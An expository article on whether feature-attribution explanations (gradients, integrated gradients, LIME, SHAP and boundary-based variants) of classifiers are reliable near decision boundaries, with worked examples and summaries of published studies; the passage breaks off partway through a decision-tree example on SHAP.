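# Are feature-attribution explanations of classifiers reliable near decision boundaries?

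## Classifiers, decision boundaries and feature attributions

A classifier is a function that takes a list of input values, such as the entries on a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, and assigns one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers compute a number for each class, the *score*, and then use a simple rule to turn the scores into a *label*. A *feature attribution* is a list of numbers, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature mattered for one prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, mostly for models too large to read directly. Critics object that the popular methods lack rigour, because someone who has the list may still be unable to say anything definite about what the classifier does. The objection is strongest near a decision boundary, where a small change in the input would change the label.

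A classifier with two classes needs only one score. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) takes the label to be the sign of the score f(x), so the threshold is 0. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) uses a probability with a threshold of 1/2. The two conventions agree if the probability is the logistic function of the score, which equals 1/2 exactly when the score is 0. Under either convention, the label contains much less information than the score, since scores of 0.2 and 20 give the same label. Attribution methods usually divide the score among the features.

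The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the label changes, which means f(x) = 0 or, with more than two classes, a tie between the two highest scores. It is typically a line or curve when there are two features, and a surface of d − 1 dimensions when there are d features. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) defines an input's distance from the boundary as the size of the smallest change that alters its label. Finding that change for a neural network requires a search. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) derives the distance exactly for a linear score f(x) = w·x + c, where w holds one weight per feature. The distance is |f(x)| divided by the length of w, and the shortest step to the boundary is parallel to w.

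### Where people ask for reasons

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write that a person may want an explanation of an automated decision to understand it, to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a different result next time. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. An applicant who only just missed the threshold has an immediate use for all three, because correcting one wrong entry in the file or earning modestly more may be enough to get approval.

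*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a similar example from medicine, in which software predicts that a patient has flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The list is meant to help the doctor decide whether to trust the prediction. If the flu score is barely above the threshold, one misreported symptom could reverse the prediction, and the doctor has good reason to want to know which one.

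In both cases, the question is how far an attribute would have to move to change the decision. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) suggests that a user might ask this of a high-reliability system. One direct answer is a *counterfactual*, an input close to the original that receives a different label. The £45,000 income is an example. There are usually many counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several, since the nearest may involve something the person cannot change. A feature attribution, by contrast, contains no second input or label, and whether someone can use it to find the boundary depends on the method and the classifier.

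### Four attribution methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the score, the list of partial derivatives φᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability to show how an input would have to move for its label to change. A positive entry means that a slight increase in the feature raises the probability, and the size of the entry gives the rate. When they trained a classifier to tell one iris species from two others, petal size had opposite signs for the two others, because one has smaller petals than the target species and the other has larger ones. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to neural networks for images. They argue that the score is approximately linear near a given image, with the gradient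 as its weights, so pixels with large derivatives are those that need to change least to affect the score most.

**Integrated gradients.** A gradient can be zero although the feature mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet without x the output would have been 0 too. Their remedy is to pick a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to x:

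φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 · 1/2 = 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

**LIME.** The method of Ribeiro and colleagues needs no derivatives, only the ability to run the classifier. It generates variants z of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, records the classifier's output f(z) for each, and fits a simple model g, usually linear, by minimising

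Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from x. A limit on the number of features keeps g short enough to read. The coefficients of this *local surrogate* are the attribution. How "local" it is depends on the width of the weighting, which the user sets. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

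**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the average output of the model when the features in the set S have their present values and the others vary. The SHAP score of feature i among d features is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

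with the sum running over all sets S that leave i out. In words, one fixes the features one after another, notes how much the average output moves when feature i's turn comes, and averages that movement over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output, or base value. Lundberg and Lee proved that within a broad class of additive attributions only this formula meets three conditions that they consider desirable. Their theorem leaves open which inputs the average should run over, and that choice is contentious.

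### A linear example

A classifier with the score f = 2a + b − 3 gives the input a = 1.2, b = 0.8 a score of 2.4 + 0.8 − 3 = 0.2, so the label is positive. The weight vector (2, 1) has length √5, about 2.24, so the straight-line distance to the boundary is 0.2/2.24 ≈ 0.09. The shortest step to it lowers a by 0.08 and b by 0.04. The formulas in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) give a distance of 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07 if only the largest change in any one feature counts, and 0.2/2 = 0.1 if the changes add up, in which case the shortest route changes only a.

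The gradient is (2, 1) at every input. For SHAP, suppose that the features are independent and each has mean 1. The average score is then 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. Fixing a at 1.2 raises the average to 0.4, and then fixing b at 0.8 lowers it to 0.2. In the other order, fixing b first lowers the average to −0.2, and fixing a then raises it by 0.4. Both orders attribute 0.4 to a and −0.2 to b. This matches Lundberg and Lee's general result for linear models with independent features, where each feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from its mean.

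| Attribution | a | b | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | change in score per unit of change in the feature |
| SHAP, means of 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | difference from the average score, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 0.4 | −0.2 | difference from the score at (1, 1), which is 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2.4 | 0.8 | difference from the score at (0, 0), which is −3 |

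The gradient and SHAP give b opposite signs, and both are correct. The gradient is 1 because raising b would raise the score. The SHAP value is −0.2 because b is lower in this case than in the average case, which lowers the score by 0.2 relative to the average. If f is a lender's score and b stands for savings, an applicant who reads the −0.2 as a gradient might conclude that savings count against the application. Cutting b to 0.5 for that reason would lower the score to −0.1 and turn an approval into a refusal.

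In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point with a single method. Integrated gradients attributes the score x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) equally to both features, (1/2, 1/2), when the baseline is (0, 0), and entirely to the second feature, (0, 1), when the baseline is (1, 0). Each result is valid for its own comparison, so an attribution is incomplete without its reference point.

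The sizes of the attributions also don't give the distance to the boundary. Multiplying the whole score by ten, to 20a + 10b − 30, changes no input's label and leaves the boundary 0.09 away, but the gradient becomes (20, 10) and the SHAP scores become (4, −2). A large attribution alone is therefore not evidence that an input is far from the boundary. For a linear classifier, dividing the score by the length of the gradient does give the distance.

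### Stability, faithfulness and guarantees

*Stability* is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it by the largest value, over inputs x′ within a small radius of x, of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

so that a high ratio means low stability. In the linear example the ratio is 0 for the gradient and at most 2 for SHAP, since moving a by 0.1 moves its SHAP score by 0.2. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers on the same kind of two-dimensional data, the explanations were steady for the linear one and varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. It is debatable how much steadiness one should demand if the classifier itself is erratic. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would let an engineer who is debugging a model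 see its erratic parts, and would want a steadier account for someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data.

An attribution can be stable near a decision boundary and still be useless. In the example, the gradient is (2, 1) on both sides of the boundary, so it does not change when the label does. Even a method that returned the same list for every input to every classifier would score perfectly on stability.

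*Faithfulness* is how well an attribution matches what the classifier does when features are changed or removed. Ribeiro and colleagues say an explanation should be locally faithful, meaning that it should match the model's behaviour near the input. A common test removes the features with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust this test because an image with pixels removed may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

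A *guarantee* is stronger than stability or faithfulness. It is a statement about the classifier that must be true if the explanation is given. Günther and colleagues start with all the functions that the classifier might be, keep those that give the observed prediction at this input, and check whether the explanation excludes any of the functions that remain. If it excludes none, it adds no information about the classifier beyond the prediction, even if it is stable and faithful.

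If we know that the score in the linear example is linear, the gradient (2, 1) and the score 0.2 at (1.2, 0.8) determine that it is 2a + b − 3, which gives us the whole boundary. Without that knowledge, many other functions fit. For example, 0.2 · exp(10(a − 1.2) + 5(b − 0.8)) has the same score and gradient at this input, but it is positive everywhere and so has no decision boundary. One line of research avoids this problem by computing other kinds of explanation, such as an abductive explanation, which is a smallest set of features whose current values fix the label whatever values the other features take.

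### Closeness, irregularity and uncertainty

Discussions of explanations "near the boundary" often confuse closeness with other properties, such as a score near the threshold. Closeness is the distance defined above, measured for one input and one trained classifier. An input can score near the threshold and still be far from the boundary, because where the score is almost flat, the input may have to change a lot to reach the threshold. Baehrens and colleagues describe such a region far from all training data, where the Gaussian process classifiers they used return a probability near 1/2 with a gradient close to zero.

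Irregularity concerns the shape of the boundary. Hill and colleagues give the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. Because the boundary near them winds, the top feature by gradient differs between them. A smoother boundary would make their explanations more similar. Hill and colleagues measure this winding by the length of the path along the boundary between two points on it. They distinguish irregularity from the explainer's own estimation error, such as the variation between two runs of LIME that draw different samples.

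In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) divide a model's uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty occurs where the classes overlap in the data, so the outcome remains ambiguous however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty occurs where there are few training examples, and more data would reduce it. A common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the predicted probability across several trained models. If five models all predict 0.55, the variance is 0. If they predict 0.15, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, the average is the same but the variance is 0.08.

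These properties may well occur together in practice. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, hypothesise that high epistemic uncertainty marks regions where the boundary is "poorly defined" and explanations are unstable. This empirical claim can fail in particular cases. For example, if the score 2a + b − 3 were learned from plentiful data, the applicant at (1.2, 0.8) would be 0.09 from the boundary, but the boundary would be straight and every retrained model would put it in nearly the same place.

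## Gradients and local linear models at a curved boundary

A linear approximation to a linear score has the same weights in any neighbourhood, but if the score curves, the size of the neighbourhood can determine which feature ranks highest. The gradient is the best linear approximation in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the input, while LIME fits its approximation to samples spread over a much larger one. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the classifier locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error. Choosing a method therefore also means choosing a neighbourhood size, often unknowingly. The paper also proves that no method can be the best in every neighbourhood.

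### One wavy boundary at several scales

Suppose a classifier has two features, a and b, and the score f = b − 0.1 sin(20a). Its boundary is the wave b = 0.1 sin(20a), which repeats every 0.31 units of a, and inputs above the wave get the positive label. The gradient of the score is (−2 cos(20a), 1). At the input (0, 0.02), the gradient is (−2, 1), so a gets twice as much weight as b. At (0.079, 0.12), just above a crest, the gradient is about (0, 1), so a gets almost no weight. Yet the two inputs differ by no more than 0.1 in either feature, and both have a score of 0.02.

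Both gradients are correct. At the first input, raising a by about 0.01 flips the label, whereas b would have to fall by 0.02 to flip it. At the second, no change in a alone can flip the label. But two applicants who compared these explanations might well conclude that the lender judged them by different rules.

The curvature of the score causes this jump, not closeness to the boundary. The gradient does not depend on b, so even at b = 5, nearly five units from the boundary, it changes from (−2, 1) to (0, 1) as a goes from 0 to 0.079. Closeness only makes the jump matter more, because near the boundary the choice of feature can determine whether a small step changes the label.

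One common remedy, called SmoothGrad, is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, averaging multiplies the cosine term by exp(−200s²). The results at a = 0 are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Averaged gradient at a = 0 | Top feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 1) | a |
| 0.01 | (−1.96, 1) | a |
| 0.05 | (−1.21, 1) | a |
| 0.1 | (−0.27, 1) | b |
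| 0.2 | (−0.0007, 1) | b |

At a = 0.079, the averaged gradient is (0, 1) regardless of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the two inputs therefore have the same top feature, and their attributions differ by 0.27 instead of 2. The averaged gradient also describes the overall trend fairly well, because over several waves b mostly separates the labels.

However, averaging the gradient hides the nearest boundary crossing. At (0, 0.02), the averaged gradient gives b nearly four times the weight of a, although a smaller change in a would flip the label. Following the averaged direction to the boundary would take 1.5 times the shortest distance. The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a different score, b − 0.0135 sin(20a), whose boundary is almost flat.

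These numbers also apply to LIME. Drawing Gaussian samples with a standard deviation of 0.1 around (0, 0.02) and fitting a linear model to their scores by least squares again gives expected coefficients of −0.27 and 1. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME converge to the same explanation in expectation. Shrinking the neighbourhood to a point isn't safe either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that a function can have any desired gradient at one input and still behave like another function everywhere else.

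### Why gradients jump

The two inputs in the example have the same score but different gradients. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, constructed such pairs for image classifiers. They started with an image, such as one of a dog, and a target attribution map, such as one computed for a cat image. They then adjusted the dog image's pixels step by step to reduce the sum of two quantities: the difference between its attribution map and the target, and the change in the classifier's output.

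They did this for 100 images with each of six attribution methods, including gradients and integrated gradients, on a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The network gave every image the same label as before, and its output vector typically changed by about 0.001. The changes to the pixels were hardly visible, but the attribution maps closely resembled the targets. One target was a picture of a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated. Results were comparable on three other network architectures.

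Dombrowski and colleagues explain this with geometry. The inputs that share a score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. If one moves along the surface, the score stays the same while the direction of the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. For a smooth network they prove that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀)

where n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, and d is the distance from p to p₀ measured along the surface. When the surface has many folds, this distance can be far greater than the straight-line distance, so two almost identical images can have very different gradients.

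In the wavy example, the curvature reaches 40 at the crests and the path between the two inputs is 0.13 long, so the theorem allows a change of up to 5.3. The actual change is 1.05. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound rules out nothing here. It explains what makes large jumps possible, but one can't use it to predict the size of a particular jump.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their surfaces of equal score are flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the explanation with each ReLU replaced by a rounded version, the softplus function log(1 + exp(βx))/β, but leave the classifier itself as it was. The bound is proportional to β, so a small β limits the jumps. In their tests, this recovered the original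 maps from manipulated images and made new manipulations harder. The method needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. Like SmoothGrad, however, it explains a smoother function than the one the classifier uses.

### Attributions taken from the boundary

Smoothing makes attributions more stable but loses detail about the nearest boundary crossing. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) instead takes the attribution from the crossing itself. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each, so the gradient at an input describes only the region that contains it. If the nearest stretch of boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular to a plane that is not part of the boundary.

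Wang and colleagues first search for the nearest input with a different label. They run three adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that look for a small change that makes a classifier err, and keep the closest result. They then compute the gradient at that point. For a single score, this gradient is perpendicular to the boundary there (a *normal vector*) and gives the direction of the shortest crossing. They call this attribution a boundary-based saliency map. They also propose a variant, boundary-based integrated gradients, which uses the boundary point as the baseline.

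The input (0, 0.12) in the wavy example has a score of 0.12. Its nearest boundary point is about (0.047, 0.081), at a distance of 0.061. The gradient at the input is (−2, 1), which makes a look twice as important as b, but at the boundary point it is (−1.19, 1), so the two features matter almost equally for the shortest crossing. Integrating the gradient from the boundary point to the input attributes 0.081 to a and 0.039 to b, which add up to the whole score because the score at the boundary is 0. Ordinary integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) attribute the full 0.12 to b and nothing to a, because a already has its baseline value.

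With more than two classes, the boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal, and its normal vector is the gradient of the difference between those scores. The boundary-based saliency map uses only the gradient of the predicted class's score, which may point in a different direction.

Wang and colleagues also state when the search is unnecessary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the input, it differs from the normal vector at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. At (0, 0.02), which is 0.009 from the wave, the gradient is (−2, 1) and the normal vector is (−1.97, 1), a difference of 0.03. At (0, 0.12), nearly seven times as far away, the difference is 0.81. For finding which way the nearest boundary lies, gradients are therefore more reliable close to the boundary, contrary to what some critics expect.

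The bound may also explain why gradients tend to look more sensible after adversarial training, in which developers alter the training examples to provoke errors and teach the network to keep the right label. Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each of 1,500 ImageNet images with the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. The average gap was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained against changes of length up to 3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the gap fell from 59.9 to 1.23.

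The improvement is more striking than it looks, because adversarial training also moves the boundary away. In the ImageNet comparison, the average distance to the boundary rose from 0.55 to 2.62. The greater distance would by itself allow a larger gap, so the gradient of the adversarially trained network must have changed very roughly a hundredfold less per unit of distance. However, part of the drop may only reflect shorter gradients, because the gap is the length of the difference between two gradient vectors and shrinks if both vectors do. The angle between them would have been a cleaner measure.

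Finding the exact nearest boundary point is computationally intractable for large ReLU networks, and the attacks found a point with another label for only 72.1% of the images in the ordinary ImageNet network. For the other 27.9%, the software returned the last point that the first attack had tried, so those "boundary" attributions came from points that had not crossed any boundary.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the attributions fell on the object, using hand-drawn boxes around the objects. For the ordinary network, boundary-based integrated gradients placed 54% of positive attribution inside the box, compared with 50% for integrated gradients with the usual baseline and 55% for SmoothGrad. For the adversarially trained network, the boundary-based figure was 74%, compared with 65% for the usual baseline and 62% for SmoothGrad. The boundary-based saliency map did no better than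 the plain gradient on either network, which suggests that one normal vector captures too little of a complicated boundary. These scores are weak evidence about reliability, because a classifier may rely on the background, in which case a faithful attribution would fall outside the box.

Other researchers have tried to reduce curvature during training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyzes a one-layer network f(x) = H(w·x). Its gradient can change per unit of distance by at most the squared length of w times the largest second derivative of H. A similar bound for integrated gradients also grows with the distance to the baseline. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), two methods gave the most concentrated attention maps. One penalizes curvature directly during training, and the other reduces it indirectly through the learning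 rate. The direct penalty needed much more computation.

### Measured boundaries of image classifiers

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how curved the boundaries are around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They also drew random directions from the space that these 50 span and measured the distance to the boundary along each.

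The boundary was close in all of these directions. A change of length 0.25 along the first direction cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 2%, and a change of the same length along the tenth cut it to 10%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so spreading a change of that length evenly would alter each value by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the usual 256-step scale. Practically every input to an ordinary image classifier is therefore near the boundary. For an adversarially trained network, the same change along the first direction reduced accuracy from 91% to 80%, and along the tenth it left accuracy at 91%.

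The normal vector gives the shortest way to another label, but Paiton and colleagues found dozens of independent directions in which another label is only somewhat farther away, and these often lead to different labels. It is therefore doubtful that a single normal vector can explain such a decision. Adversarial training increased the variety of nearby labels around images of cats, deer and dogs, but reduced it around images of birds and ships.

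They measured curvature using 50 images and ten directions per image. At every boundary point they examined, the surface bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Near the images, the boundaries of ordinary networks bowed away on average. The boundaries curved more in directions where a small change flips the label than in random directions. Adversarial training made the boundaries markedly flatter, and the training method mattered more than the architecture or the test accuracy. These results fit Wang and colleagues' explanation of why adversarially trained networks have better gradients. However, the curvature measurements come from networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs, because the calculation requires second derivatives.

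Developers can therefore influence flatness, and users could in principle measure it before trusting a gradient. Hill and colleagues, for instance, base an uncertainty estimate for explanations on the complexity of the boundary.

### LIME's sampling problem

LIME can miss a boundary, curved or not, because its samples may not reach it. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) describes the default procedure for tables of numbers. LIME draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, whichever input it is explaining. It then fits a least-squares regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and only the weighting of samples by distance makes this fit local to the input.

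The software also divides each numerical feature into intervals before fitting. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that a user therefore learns that a feature "being between 1.5 and 7.8 is important", which is different from learning the slope of the score. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that the surrogate generally has some error at the input itself, even if the classifier is linear, and that its coefficients depend on the width of the weighting. The image version does better with linear classifiers, where its coefficients are close to the sums of the partial derivatives over each patch of the image, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021). For complicated functions, the gradient at the image may be a poor guide to the coefficients.

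The default weighting is not very local. For d features, the weight is exp(−r²/σ²), where r is the distance from the input and σ = 0.75√d. If there are 30 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the input is at their mean, a sample's squared distance from the input is usually between about 22 and 38. The weights at those two distances differ only by a factor of about 2.5. Very few samples are close to the input, so the surrogate is mostly a fit to the dataset as a whole.

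In the next example, a classifier with a single feature assigns the positive label above some threshold. The 5,000 samples, a typical number for LIME, are centered on the input and have a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, the line is an unweighted fit to the labels, coded as 0 and 1.

| Distance to the threshold | Samples beyond it | Fitted slope | Typical random error of the slope | Where the fitted line reaches 1/2 |
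|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,540 | 0.352 | 1% | 0.54 |
| 3 | about 7 | 0.0044 | 38% | 113 |

When the threshold is half a standard deviation away, the surrogate locates it almost exactly, and the slope would barely change with fresh samples. When the threshold is three standard deviations away, the slope depends on the roughly seven samples that fall beyond it and varies widely between runs. The surrogate then places the threshold, where its fitted line reaches 1/2, more than a hundred standard deviations away. LIME's default weights would make this worse, because they weight each of those seven samples by about one ten-millionth or less.

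Labels can thus provide much more information for fitting a surrogate close to a straight boundary than far from it. LIME normally fits probabilities, which may keep varying far from the boundary, and its slope then describes how the probability changes around the input. Whether people want to know this is disputed. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations of classifiers should depend only on the boundary. Their example is a refused mortgage applicant, who may not care that a better credit score would have lowered the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would care what would have changed the decision. They add that the probabilities are often badly calibrated. An engineer looking for the cause of an odd probability would have reason to disagree.

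Wide samples include enough points beyond the boundary, but if the boundary is irregular they mix several pieces of it. In the wavy example, samples with a standard deviation of 0.2 cover more than one full wave, and the surrogate's coefficients are close to (0, 1) at every input. Laugel and colleagues found the same effect in a standard test set of two interlocking half-moons, where the boundary changes direction. They applied LIME with its default settings to three widely separated inputs. The three surrogate boundaries had similar slopes, and one sloped upwards where the nearest part of the true boundary sloped downwards. The surrogates matched the classifier better over a large area around the input than over a small one, although a local explanation should match it best close to the input.

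### Sampling at the boundary

The obvious fix is to narrow the weighting. Laugel and colleagues tested this and a more thorough change they call Local Surrogate. It draws samples in a growing sphere around the input until one of them has a different label. It then samples evenly in a small ball around that point and fits the linear model to the labels there. They drew test points in a small ball around each input and measured how well each surrogate separated the classifier's labels for those points, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote.

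| Dataset | LIME, default | LIME, narrower weighting | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrower weights were nearly enough for the two-dimensional half-moons but helped little elsewhere, which makes sense because weighting can't create samples where there are none. All three methods were given the same kind of test in the same place, so the comparison is fair. However, the measure requires the ball to contain both labels, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a ball may be too small to reach the boundary.

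Vlassopoulos and colleagues object that the number of samples needed to fill a ball densely grows exponentially with the number of features. Their method starts from the training examples nearest the input that have the opposite label. It repeatedly halves the line between each example and the input to find where the label changes, and keeps the crossing closest to the input. Around that point it generates samples that mostly vary a few features at a time, and fits a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. For images, it works in a compressed representation that a second network learns from the data, and expresses the result in attributes that people have annotated, such as smiling.

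They tested the method on artificial pictures of flowers, where they had defined the true boundary as two planes in attributes such as petal length and colour. A classifier learned these classes with 98.75% accuracy. Over 50 pictures, the new method's coefficients had an average similarity of 0.925 with the better-matching plane, where 1 means the same direction. A version of LIME that used the same attributes reached 0.719. A flat true boundary favours any linear surrogate, so the test mainly shows the benefit of sampling in the right place.

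The new method's benefit nearly disappeared on photographs of celebrities, where the average distance to the boundary along each method's recommended direction was 2.0 for the new method and 2.1 for the version of LIME. Yet LIME's surrogate accounted for only 33% of the variation in the classifier's probabilities. Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that a surrogate may fit the probabilities badly and still approximate the boundary well, so a low fidelity score doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

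The most recent of these repairs is Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation (*ABLE*; Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025), designed to obtain equal numbers of samples on both sides of the boundary. It generates 150 points within a distance of 0.2 of the input. From each point, an adversarial attack makes the smallest change it can find that flips the label, and a second attack on the result flips the label back. The end points of the two attacks form a pair that closely brackets the boundary. The explanation is a logistic regression fitted to the 300 end points.

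Khadka and colleagues compared four versions of ABLE, each using a different attack, against LIME and three methods derived from it, on six datasets and three types of neural network. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the classifier's probabilities that the surrogate reproduces. They measured stability by adding slight noise to the input and calculating the overlap between the top five features before and after, where 1 means the same five. The table gives averages for two versions of ABLE, for LIME, for GLIME, which builds the weights into the sampling, and for CALIME, which accounts for causal relations between features. The times are for the simplest of the three networks.

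| Method | Fidelity (R²) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, multi-step attack | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.37 |
| ABLE, single-step attack | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52.3 |

A version of ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The largest difference was on a dataset of forest types, where the multi-step version scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026. Both exceptions involved TabNet, a network designed for tabular data. In one of them, LIME scored 0.946 and the best version of ABLE scored 0.874.

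The fidelity figures exaggerate ABLE's advantage because Khadka and colleagues tested each surrogate on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood has a radius of 0.2, and a smooth classifier is nearly linear over that distance. LIME was tested over a much wider area. Vlassopoulos and colleagues had declined to compare fidelity scores across methods for this reason. The stability figures do not have this problem, and they show ABLE only slightly ahead of GLIME. ABLE's clearest advantage may be that it needs fewer queries to the classifier. Khadka and colleagues count 300 for the single-step version, compared with the 5,000 that LIME typically uses.

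Sampling at the boundary solves the shortage of informative samples, but the boundary is still curved. In the wavy example, a tight sample around the crossing nearest to (0, 0.02) weights a about twice as heavily as b, and one around the crossing nearest to (0.079, 0.12) gives almost no weight to a, so the explanation jumps just as the gradient does. A wider sample reduces the jump by blending the slope of the wave with its crest, but someone still has to choose the radius. Vlassopoulos and colleagues try a range of radii and keep the one whose direction reaches the classifier's boundary in the shortest distance.

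## Shapley values and the inputs they average over

SHAP compares the prediction with averages over the whole range of inputs, most of which are far from both the case and its nearest boundary, so it has no neighbourhood radius to choose. The wavy classifier's score, b − 0.1 sin(20a), is a sum of one term per feature, so if the features are independent, each SHAP score is that feature's term minus the term's average. If both averages are 0, the SHAP scores at (0, 0.02) are 0 for a and 0.02 for b, and at (0.079, 0.12) they are −0.1 and 0.12. Feature a therefore gets no credit at the first input, even though a tiny change in it crosses the boundary there. It gets substantial credit at the second input, although no change in a alone would cross the boundary.

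### Two decision trees, step by step

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article by Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva in *Communications of the ACM*, uses two small decision trees to argue that SHAP scores can mislead. In its example, a college wants to predict how many extracurricular activities, from 0 to 7, a student will take up. Feature 1 is 1 for honours students and 0 for others. Feature 2 is 1 for students from urban homes and 0 for others. Feature 3 is the field of study, coded as 0 for humanities, 1 for arts and 2 for sciences.

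Both trees predict 1 for every honours student and 0 for every other student except those in the arts. For non-honours arts students, the first tree predicts 4 if their home is not urban and 7 if it is, and the second predicts 2 and 3 respectively. The case to explain is (1, 1, 2), an urban honours student in the sciences, for whom both trees predict 1. Whether the prediction is 1 depends only on feature 1, honours status, because the trees predict 1 for honours students and no one else.

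The SHAP formula uses the average prediction for every set of fixed features, and in the article each average gives equal weight to all combinations of the other features. For example, fixing feature 3 alone leaves four kinds of science student. The classifier predicts 1 for the two honours kinds and 0 for the other two, so the average is 1/2. The last column of the table gives the averages for a different output, which is 1 if the class is 1 and 0 otherwise.

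| Fixed features | Combinations | First tree | Second tree | "Is the class 1?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 17/12 | 11/12 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
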